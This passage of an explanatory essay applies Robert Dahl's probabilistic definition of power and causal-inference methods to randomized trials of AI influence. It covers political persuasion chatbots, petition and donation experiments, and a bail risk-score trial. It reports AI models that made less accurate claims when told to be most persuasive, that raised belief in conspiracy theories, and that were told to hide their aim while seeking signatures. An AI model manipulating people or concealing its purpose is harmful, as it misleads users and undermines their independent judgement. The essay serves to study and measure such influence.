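# Randomized experiments as measurements of AI power over human decisions

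## How does Dahl define the amount of power, and why can an experiment measure it?

A randomized experiment, or trial, assigns participants to treatments by chance. In trials of artificial intelligence (AI), some participants talk with a chatbot, receive a machine's advice or see a particular ranking of search results, while others do not. Researchers then compare what the two groups do. If 50 percent of one group supports a policy and 40 percent of the other does, the result is a difference of 10 percentage points. Researchers use such differences to gauge how strongly AI systems influence human decisions.

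The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), defined the amount of power one party has over another as a difference between two probabilities. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, traces the effort to measure influence from Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan's book *Power and Society* (1950), through the work of Herbert Simon and James March, to Dahl, who acknowledged a heavy debt to March. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, thinks Dahl's definition may still be the standard one, although he considers it flawed.

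Dahl's difference and the experimenter's difference have the same form. Random assignment matters because whether they are the same quantity depends on what causes the first party to act.

### From a street corner to a formula

Dahl's intuitive idea is that the more A can get B to do things "that B would not otherwise do", the more power A has over B. In his first example, a man on a street corner tells himself that he commands all drivers on the street to keep to the right. They do, but most people would think him mentally ill if he insisted that he had power over them. In the second, a policeman stands in the middle of an intersection where most traffic goes straight ahead. He orders the cars to turn, and they do. It seems natural to say that he has power over the drivers. In both examples the drivers' behaviour matches an earlier order, but only the policeman's drivers would have done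 something else without it.

The statement that A has power over B is not very informative, so Dahl asks for four more elements, which he illustrates with the US President and Congress. The base of A's power consists of the resources A can exploit, such as the President's patronage, constitutional veto and charm. The means is the act by which A exploits them, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. The scope is the set of responses in B that A can affect, such as passing or killing a bill. Dahl states the amount as a probability and insists that nobody can specify it without naming the means and the scope. For an AI shopping assistant, the base might include shoppers' trust and a prominent place on the page, the means is a recommendation, and the scope is what shoppers buy.

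For the amount, Dahl takes the simplest case, in which A either performs some act w or does not, and B either makes some response x or does not. He writes M, from the German *Macht*, for the amount of power:

M = P(x | A does w) − P(x | A does not do w)

The vertical bar means "given that". If the Senate votes to raise taxes with probability 0.4 when the President makes a television appeal, and with probability 0.1 when he makes none, M is 0.3.

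Dahl's fuller example is a student named Jones, who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks Jones to read it, the chance stays at one in a hundred, so M is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. If Dahl threatens to fail Jones in the course, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Only the means differs between the two calculations, so each value of M applies to a particular act by A rather than to A in general.

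Parietti objects that Dahl's intuitive definition is circular. "Can" already means "has the power to", so under the definition, A has power if A has the power to get something from B. The formula avoids this objection because it doesn't contain the word "can". Parietti anticipates this reply and answers that the formula would then give the conditions for detecting power without explaining what power is. That may be right as philosophy, but a measurement only requires a way to detect power.

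### The properties of M

Dahl sets two conditions on the power relation before calculating the amount of power. First, A's action has to precede B's response, even if only briefly. He imagines a company whose president announces policies, with which the top officials immediately comply. An investigator then discovers that the head of the sales department had first proposed every one of those policies to the president. Second, A and B need some connection, or at least an opportunity for one.

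M ranges from −1 to 1. It is zero when B is equally likely to do x whether or not A acts, and Dahl equates this absence of power with statistical independence. It is 1 when B always does x if A acts and never does x otherwise. It is negative when A's action makes B less likely to do x. Dahl imagines a case in which his son would have stayed home, but always goes swimming if Dahl asks him to stay and mow the lawn. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, calls this a spite reaction and points out that if A expects it, A can still get the desired result by ordering the opposite. A chatbot would have a negative M if its arguments drove people away from the position it argued for.

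The calculation does not depend on A's intentions. A researcher may consider A's aims when deciding which response counts as x, but the subtraction is the same whatever those aims are. Baldwin disputes that Dahl's concept includes accidental influence, arguing that in ordinary English "getting" someone to do something implies a purpose, as when a parent tells a son to get a haircut. This is a fair reading of Dahl's informal sentence, but it does not fit the formula, because Dahl writes in the same article that M is independent of the intent of A. A researcher can therefore calculate M for a ranking algorithm without first deciding whether an algorithm intends anything, though this leaves open whether to call an unintended effect "power".

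Dahl confined power to relations among people, mostly to keep the subject manageable, and he counted groups, offices and governments as possible actors. The arithmetic doesn't depend on that restriction, and AI researchers have since used closely related definitions for machines. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an AI's advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Oberman measures the AI's power by how far its messages can move the person from that default. Suppose the AI recommends x, which the person would never do by default. The person then does x with probability ε, so Dahl's M is ε − 0 = ε. The measures differ in that Oberman takes the largest deviation that any strategy of messages could produce, while M describes the effect of one act.

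### Why the formula alone is not enough

Dahl avoided the question of whether power is a kind of cause because he did not want to take on the problems that philosophers since David Hume have found in causation. This left a gap in his definition, because his formula contains only conditional probabilities. One can compute those from any record of what A and B did, even if A had no effect on B.

Statisticians call the same expression the risk difference. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines it as the probability of an outcome among those who received a treatment minus the probability among those who did not. Like Dahl's M, it is zero exactly when treatment and outcome are independent. But the textbook lists it among measures of association, and an association can differ greatly from the treatment's effect. In data on a job training programme that Ding reanalyses,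 people who took the training earned about $8,506 less than those who did not. After adjustment for the background characteristics in the data, they earned about $1,068 more. The unadjusted gap probably arose because people who enter such a programme have poorer prospects to begin with.

Dahl's intuitive idea requires comparing what B does with what the same B would otherwise have done. Riker saw that this ties the definition to a "recipe" notion of cause, in which one event causes another if people can make the second happen by making the first happen. He disliked this notion for scientific purposes because a recipe takes everything except the one manipulated factor as given, so it cannot fully explain why an outcome occurred. That restriction is acceptable and even welcome in a trial, since a trial tests a recipe. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defended the same narrowing,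 arguing that statistics should concentrate on measuring the effects of causes and leave aside the search for the causes of a given effect.

### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Potential outcomes are the standard way to express "what B would otherwise have done." Each person has one outcome that would occur with the treatment and another without it, and the causal effect on that person is the difference between the two. Donald Rubin, in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008), credits the formal idea to Jerzy Neyman, who used it for randomized experiments in 1923. Rubin extended the notation to other kinds of study in a 1974 paper.

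No one can see both outcomes for the same person. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year in either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. At the end of the year the child has one test score, and the score the child would have earned in the other programme does not exist. The same problem applies to Jones. Dahl either threatens him or does not, so the probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 are suppositions that observing Jones alone could not confirm.

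Holland's statistical solution is to estimate the average effect over many people instead of the effect on a single person.

Write pᵢ(1) for the probability that participant i does x if A does w, and pᵢ(0) for the probability that the same participant does x if A does not do w. Dahl's M for this participant is

Mᵢ = pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0)

Now average over all participants. The average of a set of differences equals the difference between the averages:

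average of Mᵢ = average of pᵢ(1) − average of pᵢ(0)

This step is only arithmetic, but it makes the measurement possible, because the two averages on the right no longer have to come from the same people. Next, let a coin toss decide for each participant whether A does w. The toss has no connection with anything about the participants, so those who get heads are a random sample of everyone in the trial, and the share of them who do x estimates the average of pᵢ(1). The share among those who get tails estimates the average of pᵢ(0) in the same way. Subtracting one share from the other gives

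share doing x in the treated group − share doing x in the comparison group ≈ average of Mᵢ

Statisticians call the quantity on the right the average treatment effect. *A Survey of Causal Inference Frameworks* (2022) explains that randomization balances the unobserved characteristics of participants as well as the observed ones. Adjustment for background characteristics can account only for those that were observed. The balance from randomization is approximate in any single trial and improves as the groups grow.

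M is an average, so opposite effects on different people partly cancel out. Suppose that, of ten shoppers, five would buy a certain kettle whatever happens, two would buy it only if an assistant recommended it, one would buy it only if the assistant did not, and two would never buy it. Seven buy with the recommendation and six without it, so M is 0.1, but the recommendation changes what three people do, one of them in the opposite direction. This cannot be worked out from the two shares in a trial, because many different mixtures of people would produce the same 0.1.

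The derivation also assumes that one participant's outcome does not depend on what other participants receive. Susan Athey and Guido Imbens explain in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) that without this assumption, each person in a trial of N people has 2 to the power N potential outcomes, one for each way of assigning everyone to the two groups. In a trial of ten people, each person has 1,024 potential outcomes instead of two. Researchers call a violation of this assumption interference, and it is likely wherever people talk to each other about what an AI told them.

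### Effects on other scales

Some trials report an odds ratio instead of a difference in shares. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, each randomly assigned a Black-sounding or a White-sounding name. The odds of a callback were about 1.55 times as high for the White-sounding names. M cannot be calculated from this ratio alone, because it also depends on the starting probability. The same ratio would raise a probability of 0.05 to about 0.075, giving an M of 0.025, and a probability of 0.50 to about 0.61, giving an M of 0.11.

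Other trials record answers on a scale, such as agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The average treatment effect is then the difference between two mean scores. Researchers often divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around their mean. If the standard deviation is 25 points and a conversation with a chatbot raises the mean by 5 points, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. This lets researchers compare a trial that uses a 100-point scale with one that uses a 7-point scale.

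An effect in standard deviations is not a probability, however, and Dahl's M is a change in the probability of a definite response. To convert the effect into M, a researcher has to pick a threshold. Suppose that the answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, and that x means scoring above 50. An upward shift of 0.2 standard deviations then raises the share doing x from 50 to about 58 percent, so M is 0.08. If x means scoring above 90, as it might for people committed enough to act on their view, the same shift raises the share from about 5.5 to 8.1 percent, so M is under 0.03. The same effect in standard deviations can therefore correspond to quite different amounts of power, depending on how many people are close to the threshold.

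### The chameleon problem

Dahl had trouble separating influence from association in his own research. With March and a colleague, Nasatir, he tried to rank 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. The formula compares what the Senate does when a senator works for a bill with what it does when he does nothing. But nobody had kept systematic records of what senators did before each vote. The researchers therefore used each senator's own recorded vote as a sign of his earlier position, and compared how often the Senate passed measures he voted for with how often it passed measures he voted against.

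Suppose a senator takes no position in advance and always votes the way he expects the majority to vote. If he always guessed correctly, the Senate would pass every measure he supported and defeat every measure he opposed, so he would rank at the top without influencing anyone. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. He illustrated a special case, the satellite, with two real senators who both ranked high. If Senator Hoey had always followed the powerful Senator George, he would have ranked as high as George, though Dahl stressed that he had no evidence that Hoey did so. March (1955), in *An Introduction to the Theory and Measurement of Influence*, had already given a similar warning. The premiers of Hungary and Romania appeared to act in step, but this did not show that either influenced the other.

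Dahl thought the problem was easy to solve in concept, by counting chameleon behaviour as doing nothing. In practice, this would require observations of what each senator did before the roll call, and he doubted that such data existed for the Senate or most other institutions. Even good records might not be enough, because a chameleon who announced his position a week before the vote would meet Dahl's condition that the action come first, even though he was only guessing how the vote would go.

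Randomizing A's act removes this difficulty. If a coin toss decided whether Hoey worked for or against a bill, his position could not depend on a forecast of the vote. If he were only a chameleon, the Senate would pass bills about equally often after heads and after tails, and M would be about zero. Nobody can randomize a senator's position, but the operator of an AI system can easily randomize its output, so researchers studying AI influence are in a far better position than Dahl was.

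It is also more necessary there, because many AI systems are built to predict. For example, a hypothetical shopping assistant recommends either a steel kettle or a glass one. Of 1,000 shoppers, 480 will buy steel regardless, 480 will buy glass regardless, and 40 will buy whichever kettle the assistant recommends. The assistant predicts from each shopper's browsing history which kettle they will buy, and recommends that one. The first two columns of figures show the usage logs, and the last two show the expected result if a coin toss determines the recommendation.

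| Type of shopper | Logs: steel recommended | Logs: glass recommended | Coin toss: steel recommended | Coin toss: glass recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys steel regardless | 455 | 25 | 240 | 240 |
| Buys glass regardless | 25 | 455 | 240 | 240 |
| Follows the recommendation | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total who buy steel | 475 of 500 (0.95) | 25 of 500 (0.05) | 260 of 500 (0.52) | 240 of 500 (0.48) |

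Anyone who computed M from the logs would get 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and conclude that the assistant almost entirely determines what people buy. With random recommendations, M is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04, which matches the 40 shoppers in 1,000 who follow the advice. The other 0.86 arises because the assistant is good at predicting what shoppers would have bought anyway. A real trial would need more than 1,000 shoppers to detect so small an effect. With 500 in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.06, too wide to distinguish 0.04 from zero. With 10,000 in each group, it shrinks to about ±0.014.

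### What "A does not do w" stands for

The M of 0.04 compares recommending steel with recommending glass. Dahl likewise compared working for a bill in the Senate with working against it, and he noted that the difference is the sum of two smaller effects, each measured against doing nothing. In the kettle shop, suppose that the 40 persuadable shoppers would split evenly if the assistant stayed silent. Half of all shoppers would then buy steel, and a recommendation for steel would have an M of 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02. The operator could also let the assistant keep predicting as usual and toss a coin to decide whether each shopper sees the recommendation. About 95 percent of those who see it would buy the kettle that the assistant picked for them, compared with 93 percent of those who don't, so M is again 0.02.

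So the researcher has to choose what goes in the second half of Dahl's formula. Holland makes the general point that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". Dahl's policeman has a large M compared with an empty intersection, but his M might be close to zero compared with a traffic light that gives the same signal, even though the drivers obey him just as readily.

Trials of AI differ in their comparison condition, meaning what the other group gets. Suppose that 50 percent of people support a policy after a chatbot argues for it. The figures below are invented, and only the comparison condition changes from row to row.

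| Comparison condition | Support in that group | M of the chatbot | What the difference captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI and no message | 0.40 | 0.10 | The whole experience of the conversation |
| A neutral chat with the same AI on another subject | 0.41 | 0.09 | The arguments, apart from any effect of chatting with an AI |
| A static text with the same arguments | 0.46 | 0.04 | What live conversation adds to the written case |
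| A human who argues for the policy | 0.48 | 0.02 | The AI's advantage over a person |

All four values of M correctly describe the same chatbot. The M of 0.02 against a human persuader is small because the human in this example also moved support by eight percentage points, not because the chatbot is weak. Which row matters depends on what would happen without the AI. The last row is relevant if a campaign plans to replace human canvassers with chatbots. The first row, where the effect is five times as large, is relevant if the campaign plans to contact people whom nobody would otherwise have approached. Two trials may therefore report different effects only because they used different comparison conditions.

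### A defective measure and a known defect

Dahl did not expect that researchers would often be able to observe M itself. He closed his article with a dialogue between a "conceptual" theoretician and a strict "operationalist", who believes that a concept is just the procedure used to measure it. The operationalist objects that the necessary data rarely exist, so every study ends up with its own makeshift measure. He suggests that it would be more honest to drop the word "power" and speak of Power 1, Power 2 and so on. The theoretician grants nearly all of this but keeps the concept as a standard for judging the makeshift measures. He replies that even if researchers have to settle for poor measures, "at least we shall know that they are defective and in what ways."

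The same test applies to a trial of AI influence. The trial estimates an average effect over its participants, whereas Dahl's M measures the power of a particular A over a particular B. The trial covers one means and one scope, and Dahl saw no valid way to combine scope, the number of people affected and the change in probability into a single scale. The estimate also depends on the comparison condition. The Senate ranking shared several of these limits, and a senator could also rank first just by guessing well how the Senate would vote.

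## How far does AI persuasion move people in controlled trials?

Some of the largest trials of AI influence concern political persuasion, and most follow the same design. Participants rate how far they agree with a policy statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them either to a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement or to a comparison condition. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again.

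In Dahl's terms, the chatbot is A, the participant is B, the conversation is the means, and the second rating is the response. The comparison condition is often a chat with an AI about an unrelated subject such as recycling.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable even without the first rating, but adjusting for it makes the estimate more precise, because people's opinions before a ten-minute chat predict most of what they will say after it. The first rating also shows who disagreed at the start, and the effects on those people are usually larger.

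### Shifts in stated opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Nineteen large language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants' agreement with the model's position was an average of 9.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than that of people who had no persuasive conversation. Among those who had disagreed at the start, the difference was 15.2 points. These figures, which the researchers call percentage points, measure how far agreement shifted, not the share of participants who changed sides.

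Much of this effect did not depend on conversation. The researchers also gave some participants a 200-word persuasive message to read. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points further in conversation than through a message, a 52 percent increase. These figures imply that the message moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10.5, so the live exchange contributed about a third of the total. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in two American studies. The results may be compatible, since a smaller trial can easily miss a difference of three or four points.

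The effect also varied with how developers and researchers had set up the model. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, moved opinion by 8.6 and 11.8 points. They differed in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. By comparison, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of only about 1.6 points.

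Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to make the models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, had the chatbot draft at least twelve replies at each turn, and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Tailoring the arguments to the participant's background and earlier answers added less than half a point.

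Instructions mattered too. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from political psychology, including moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, did worse than the basic instruction. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and initial opponents by 26.5. An M for "GPT-4o" is therefore incomplete without the version and the instructions.

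The most persuasive settings also tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling one model to make up information increased its share of inaccurate claims without making it more persuasive. Its persuasiveness may have depended on how many relevant-sounding claims it made, whether or not they were true. In related trials, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

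Opinions about candidates may be harder to move than opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, December 2025) describes trials during national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which participants were randomly assigned to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the American trial had more than 2,000 participants, and that about six minutes with an AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This is much less than the 15.2-point shift among people who disagreed with a policy statement in the British experiments, though the countries, models and questions all differed.

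Even so, Lin and colleagues found larger effects than researchers typically find for traditional video advertisements. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects did not depend on hiding its purpose. If one group talks with an AI for Harris and the other with an AI for Trump, the gap between the groups adds the sizes of two opposite effects, as Dahl's comparison of working for a bill and working against it did.

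### How long the shifts last

Dahl's formula doesn't include the timing of B's response, but timing matters for political opinions because a campaign that persuades someone in June needs the effect to last until the election. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after one month and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

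*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with human persuaders, has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the original conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

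Participants in these trials might guess what the researchers hope to find and change their second rating to please them. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect still visible months later is hard to explain this way. That is reasonable, but it supports only the 1.9 points that lasted. The follow-up cannot show how much of the original 12.9-point effect was a real change of mind that later faded.

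### Comparisons with human persuaders

To say that an AI is more persuasive than a person is to compare two values of M. If researchers measure both against the same neutral chat, the neutral chat drops out of the subtraction:

M(AI) − M(human) = [P(x | AI) − P(x | neutral chat)] − [P(x | human) − P(x | neutral chat)] = P(x | AI) − P(x | human)

The same holds for average ratings. A trial that only compares AI with humans can therefore rank them, but it needs a neutral group to show how much either one influences people.

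The trials by Hackenburg and colleagues had both. They included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The first three experiments covered ten British policy proposals that the debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them best. Several groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows shifts in agreement on a 100-point scale.

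| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Their effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online workers with no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
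| 56 elite debaters | At least semifinalists in major international competitions, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Adding the last two columns gives an effect of about 13 points for the AI in every row. The debaters, who included four world champions, had an effect nearly two thirds as large. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each layperson and debater, and none of these 275 estimates exceeded the AI's average.

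Coaching did little to make debaters more persuasive. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could easily be chance.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits also reduced the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Because length and speed changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects, although the number of claims closely tracked persuasiveness across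 all the groups.

The platform's rules may have widened the gap. Persuaders could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they also ruled out prepared answers, which a campaign worker could use in an ordinary text exchange. The canvassers also had to persuade strangers in writing, so the result doesn't show how canvassers speaking on a doorstep would compare with an AI.

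One result is a yes/no outcome, so it converts directly to M. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with different groups of humans. The overall difference was 16.5 percentage points, so M is 0.165 for these opponents if x is "ends up supporting the proposal" and the comparison condition is a human persuader. M is not 0.48, because some opponents would have given a different answer when asked again even after a neutral chat.

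Earlier trials did not show such a clear advantage for AI. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The estimates varied widely, with some favouring AI and others favouring humans, and they attributed about 76 percent of this variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance.

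Hölbling and colleagues' search ended in May 2025, so their meta-analysis covers models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of its 12 comparisons used a single written message. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the model, the format and the topic account for most of the spread in results, and that this is why newer trials, with better models in live conversation, find AI more persuasive than humans. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis is weak evidence for it. When Hölbling and colleagues examined format alone, conversations had an advantage of only about 0.05 standard deviations over single messages, which could be chance. When they added the model and the topic to the same equation, the advantage rose to 0.49. That equation has five predictors and only 12 data points, so such a large change is a warning sign, and the researchers caution that the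 equation may fit noise. The British experiments that randomly assigned people to a message or a conversation are better evidence that format matters.

The newer evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took part in both the 2025 British experiments and the contest with human persuaders, and both projects recruited British participants through Prolific. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes dozens of its studies, with over 80,000 participants in total. The samples are large, but agreement between these trials is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams in different countries would be.

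### Opinions and acts

In Dahl's terms, agreeing with a petition and signing it are different responses within the scope of an AI's power, and the AI can have a large M for one and a small M for the other. Someone who has always wanted to protect woodland may rate a petition at 95 both before and after a conversation, yet sign it only because the chatbot asked. Someone else may move from 20 to 45 and still not want to sign. A trial that records only ratings would show no effect on the first person and a large effect on the second.

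*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of response in two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. Models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the models not to reveal this aim. To count as having signed, participants had to open a petition page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and submit the form. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

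The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Because each person either signs or doesn't, these increases directly give the average M, which is 0.128 in the first experiment and 0.197 in the second.

Changes in opinion cannot easily explain such a large increase in signing. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. If people sign whenever their support passes some fixed level, and support follows a bell curve, that shift would move at most about 6 percent of people past the level. The increase in signing was more than three times as large, so the conversations probably also made people readier to act on the support they already had. The researchers' breakdown by earlier opinion fits this explanation. The conversations raised support ratings mainly among people who had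 not supported the petition beforehand, but increased signing mainly among those who had.

The most effective strategies also differed between opinions and signatures. In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but signatures rose by about the same amount either way. In the second, the same instruction was among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight for signatures, which it raised by 16.2 percentage points. The best instruction for signatures let the model mix any of the strategies and raised them by 23.7 points. The other instructions included helping people plan exactly when and how they would act, and leading them step by step from shared values to a pledge.

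Hackenburg and colleagues also report that the effects on opinions and on signatures were uncorrelated. This correlation is across versions of the treatment rather than across people, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. The estimates are also imprecise. The first experiment gave a correlation of 0.05 across only 15 combinations of model and instructions, so the true value could lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. The second compared only eight strategies, so its estimate is even less precise. The results for the factual instruction are stronger evidence that AI systems may rank differently by their effect on opinions than by their effect on actions.

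Results depend heavily on the exact choice of x, as the donation experiments show. In the first petition experiment, participants who had talked with a persuasive AI gave the organisation an average of 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. In the fourth experiment comparing AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

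The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The ratio compares effects on the amount of money given. If x is instead "gives something", the AI's lead over the canvassers was 6 percentage points, or an M of 0.06. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts by people who gave. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on what people gave.

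These acts required little of the participants. Signing took a name and an email address, and the donations came out of money the researchers had just given them. A vote takes more effort and usually comes long after the conversation. Because ballots are secret, trials also have to rely on what people say about their vote. The participants were paid to take part and spent several minutes reading what the AI wrote. A field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), had a much less striking result.

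## How much do people's decisions change when an AI gives advice?

In the persuasion trials, researchers chose the position that the chatbot argued for. People who ask an AI for advice usually already have a decision to make, such as which fund to buy or how to treat a patient, and the AI may recommend what they would have chosen alone. Researchers can therefore randomize either whether people get advice or what the advice recommends. The same adviser can have no average effect in one kind of trial and a large effect in the other.

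### Providing advice and changing its content

Suppose people choose between two options and pick option x 30 percent of the time when they decide alone. When they get advice, they follow it 40 percent of the time, whatever it recommends, and otherwise choose as they would have alone.

If researchers give everyone advice and randomize its content, the results are:

P(x | advised to choose x) = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.58

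P(x | advised against x) = 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18

M = 0.58 − 0.18 = 0.40

The people who ignore the advice choose x equally often in both groups, so they cancel out in the subtraction, and M is the rate at which people follow the advice.

Now suppose that researchers randomize who gets advice, and that the adviser recommends x in a random 30 percent of cases. People with advice choose x in 58 percent of the cases where it is recommended and 18 percent of the others. Overall, they choose it in 0.30 × 0.58 + 0.70 × 0.18 = 0.30 of cases, as often as people without advice. But the recommendation differs from what the person would have chosen without advice in 42 percent of cases, and people follow it in 40 percent of those, so the advice changes about 17 percent of all decisions. The average does not change because half of these changes are towards x and half are away from it.

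Advice changes how often people choose x by f × (r − b), where f is the rate at which people follow the advice, r is how often the adviser recommends x, and b is how often people choose x without advice. The table applies this formula to four advisers with the same f.

| When the adviser recommends x | Share choosing x with advice | Effect of providing advice | Share of decisions altered |
|---|---|---|---|
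| Always | 0.58 | +0.28 | 0.28 |
| In a random 30% of cases | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Never | 0.18 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Only when the person would choose x anyway | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The last adviser is a chameleon in Dahl's sense and changes nothing. Yet a trial that randomizes the content of advice would give an M of 0.40 for all four advisers, because it replaces their usual recommendations with random ones. It measures how far people would move if the recommendations changed, whereas a trial that randomizes whether people receive advice measures the average effect of the recommendations the adviser actually makes.

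Researchers can find some of the hidden changes by also recording what the adviser would have recommended to the people who got no advice, and comparing how often decisions match the recommendation in each group. For the adviser in the second row, 58 percent of decisions match without advice and 75 percent match with it, although the share choosing x stays at 30 percent.

### A risk score for judges

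*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial that allows this comparison. At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers had a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in randomly selected cases. The figures below come from 1,891 cases in the trial's interim data.

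| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the formula recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail where the formula recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

If x is cash bail, the M of providing the score is about 0.004. But the share of decisions that matched the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The score apparently made the judge more likely to impose cash bail in some cases and less likely in others. It changed at least about one decision in 18, and more if it sometimes led the judge to decide against the recommendation.

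These changes did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The formula's recommendations would have been worse than the judge's decisions, partly because the formula more often recommended requiring bail from people who would not have committed a crime if released. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review, concludes that AI decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The Wisconsin result fits that conclusion, although a researcher who looked only at the overall bail rate would have missed the effect.

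Randomizing the content of these recommendations would be unethical, since a false score might keep someone in jail. Trials that randomize content therefore mostly use quiz questions, invented patients or small sums of money.

### Good and bad advice about a fund

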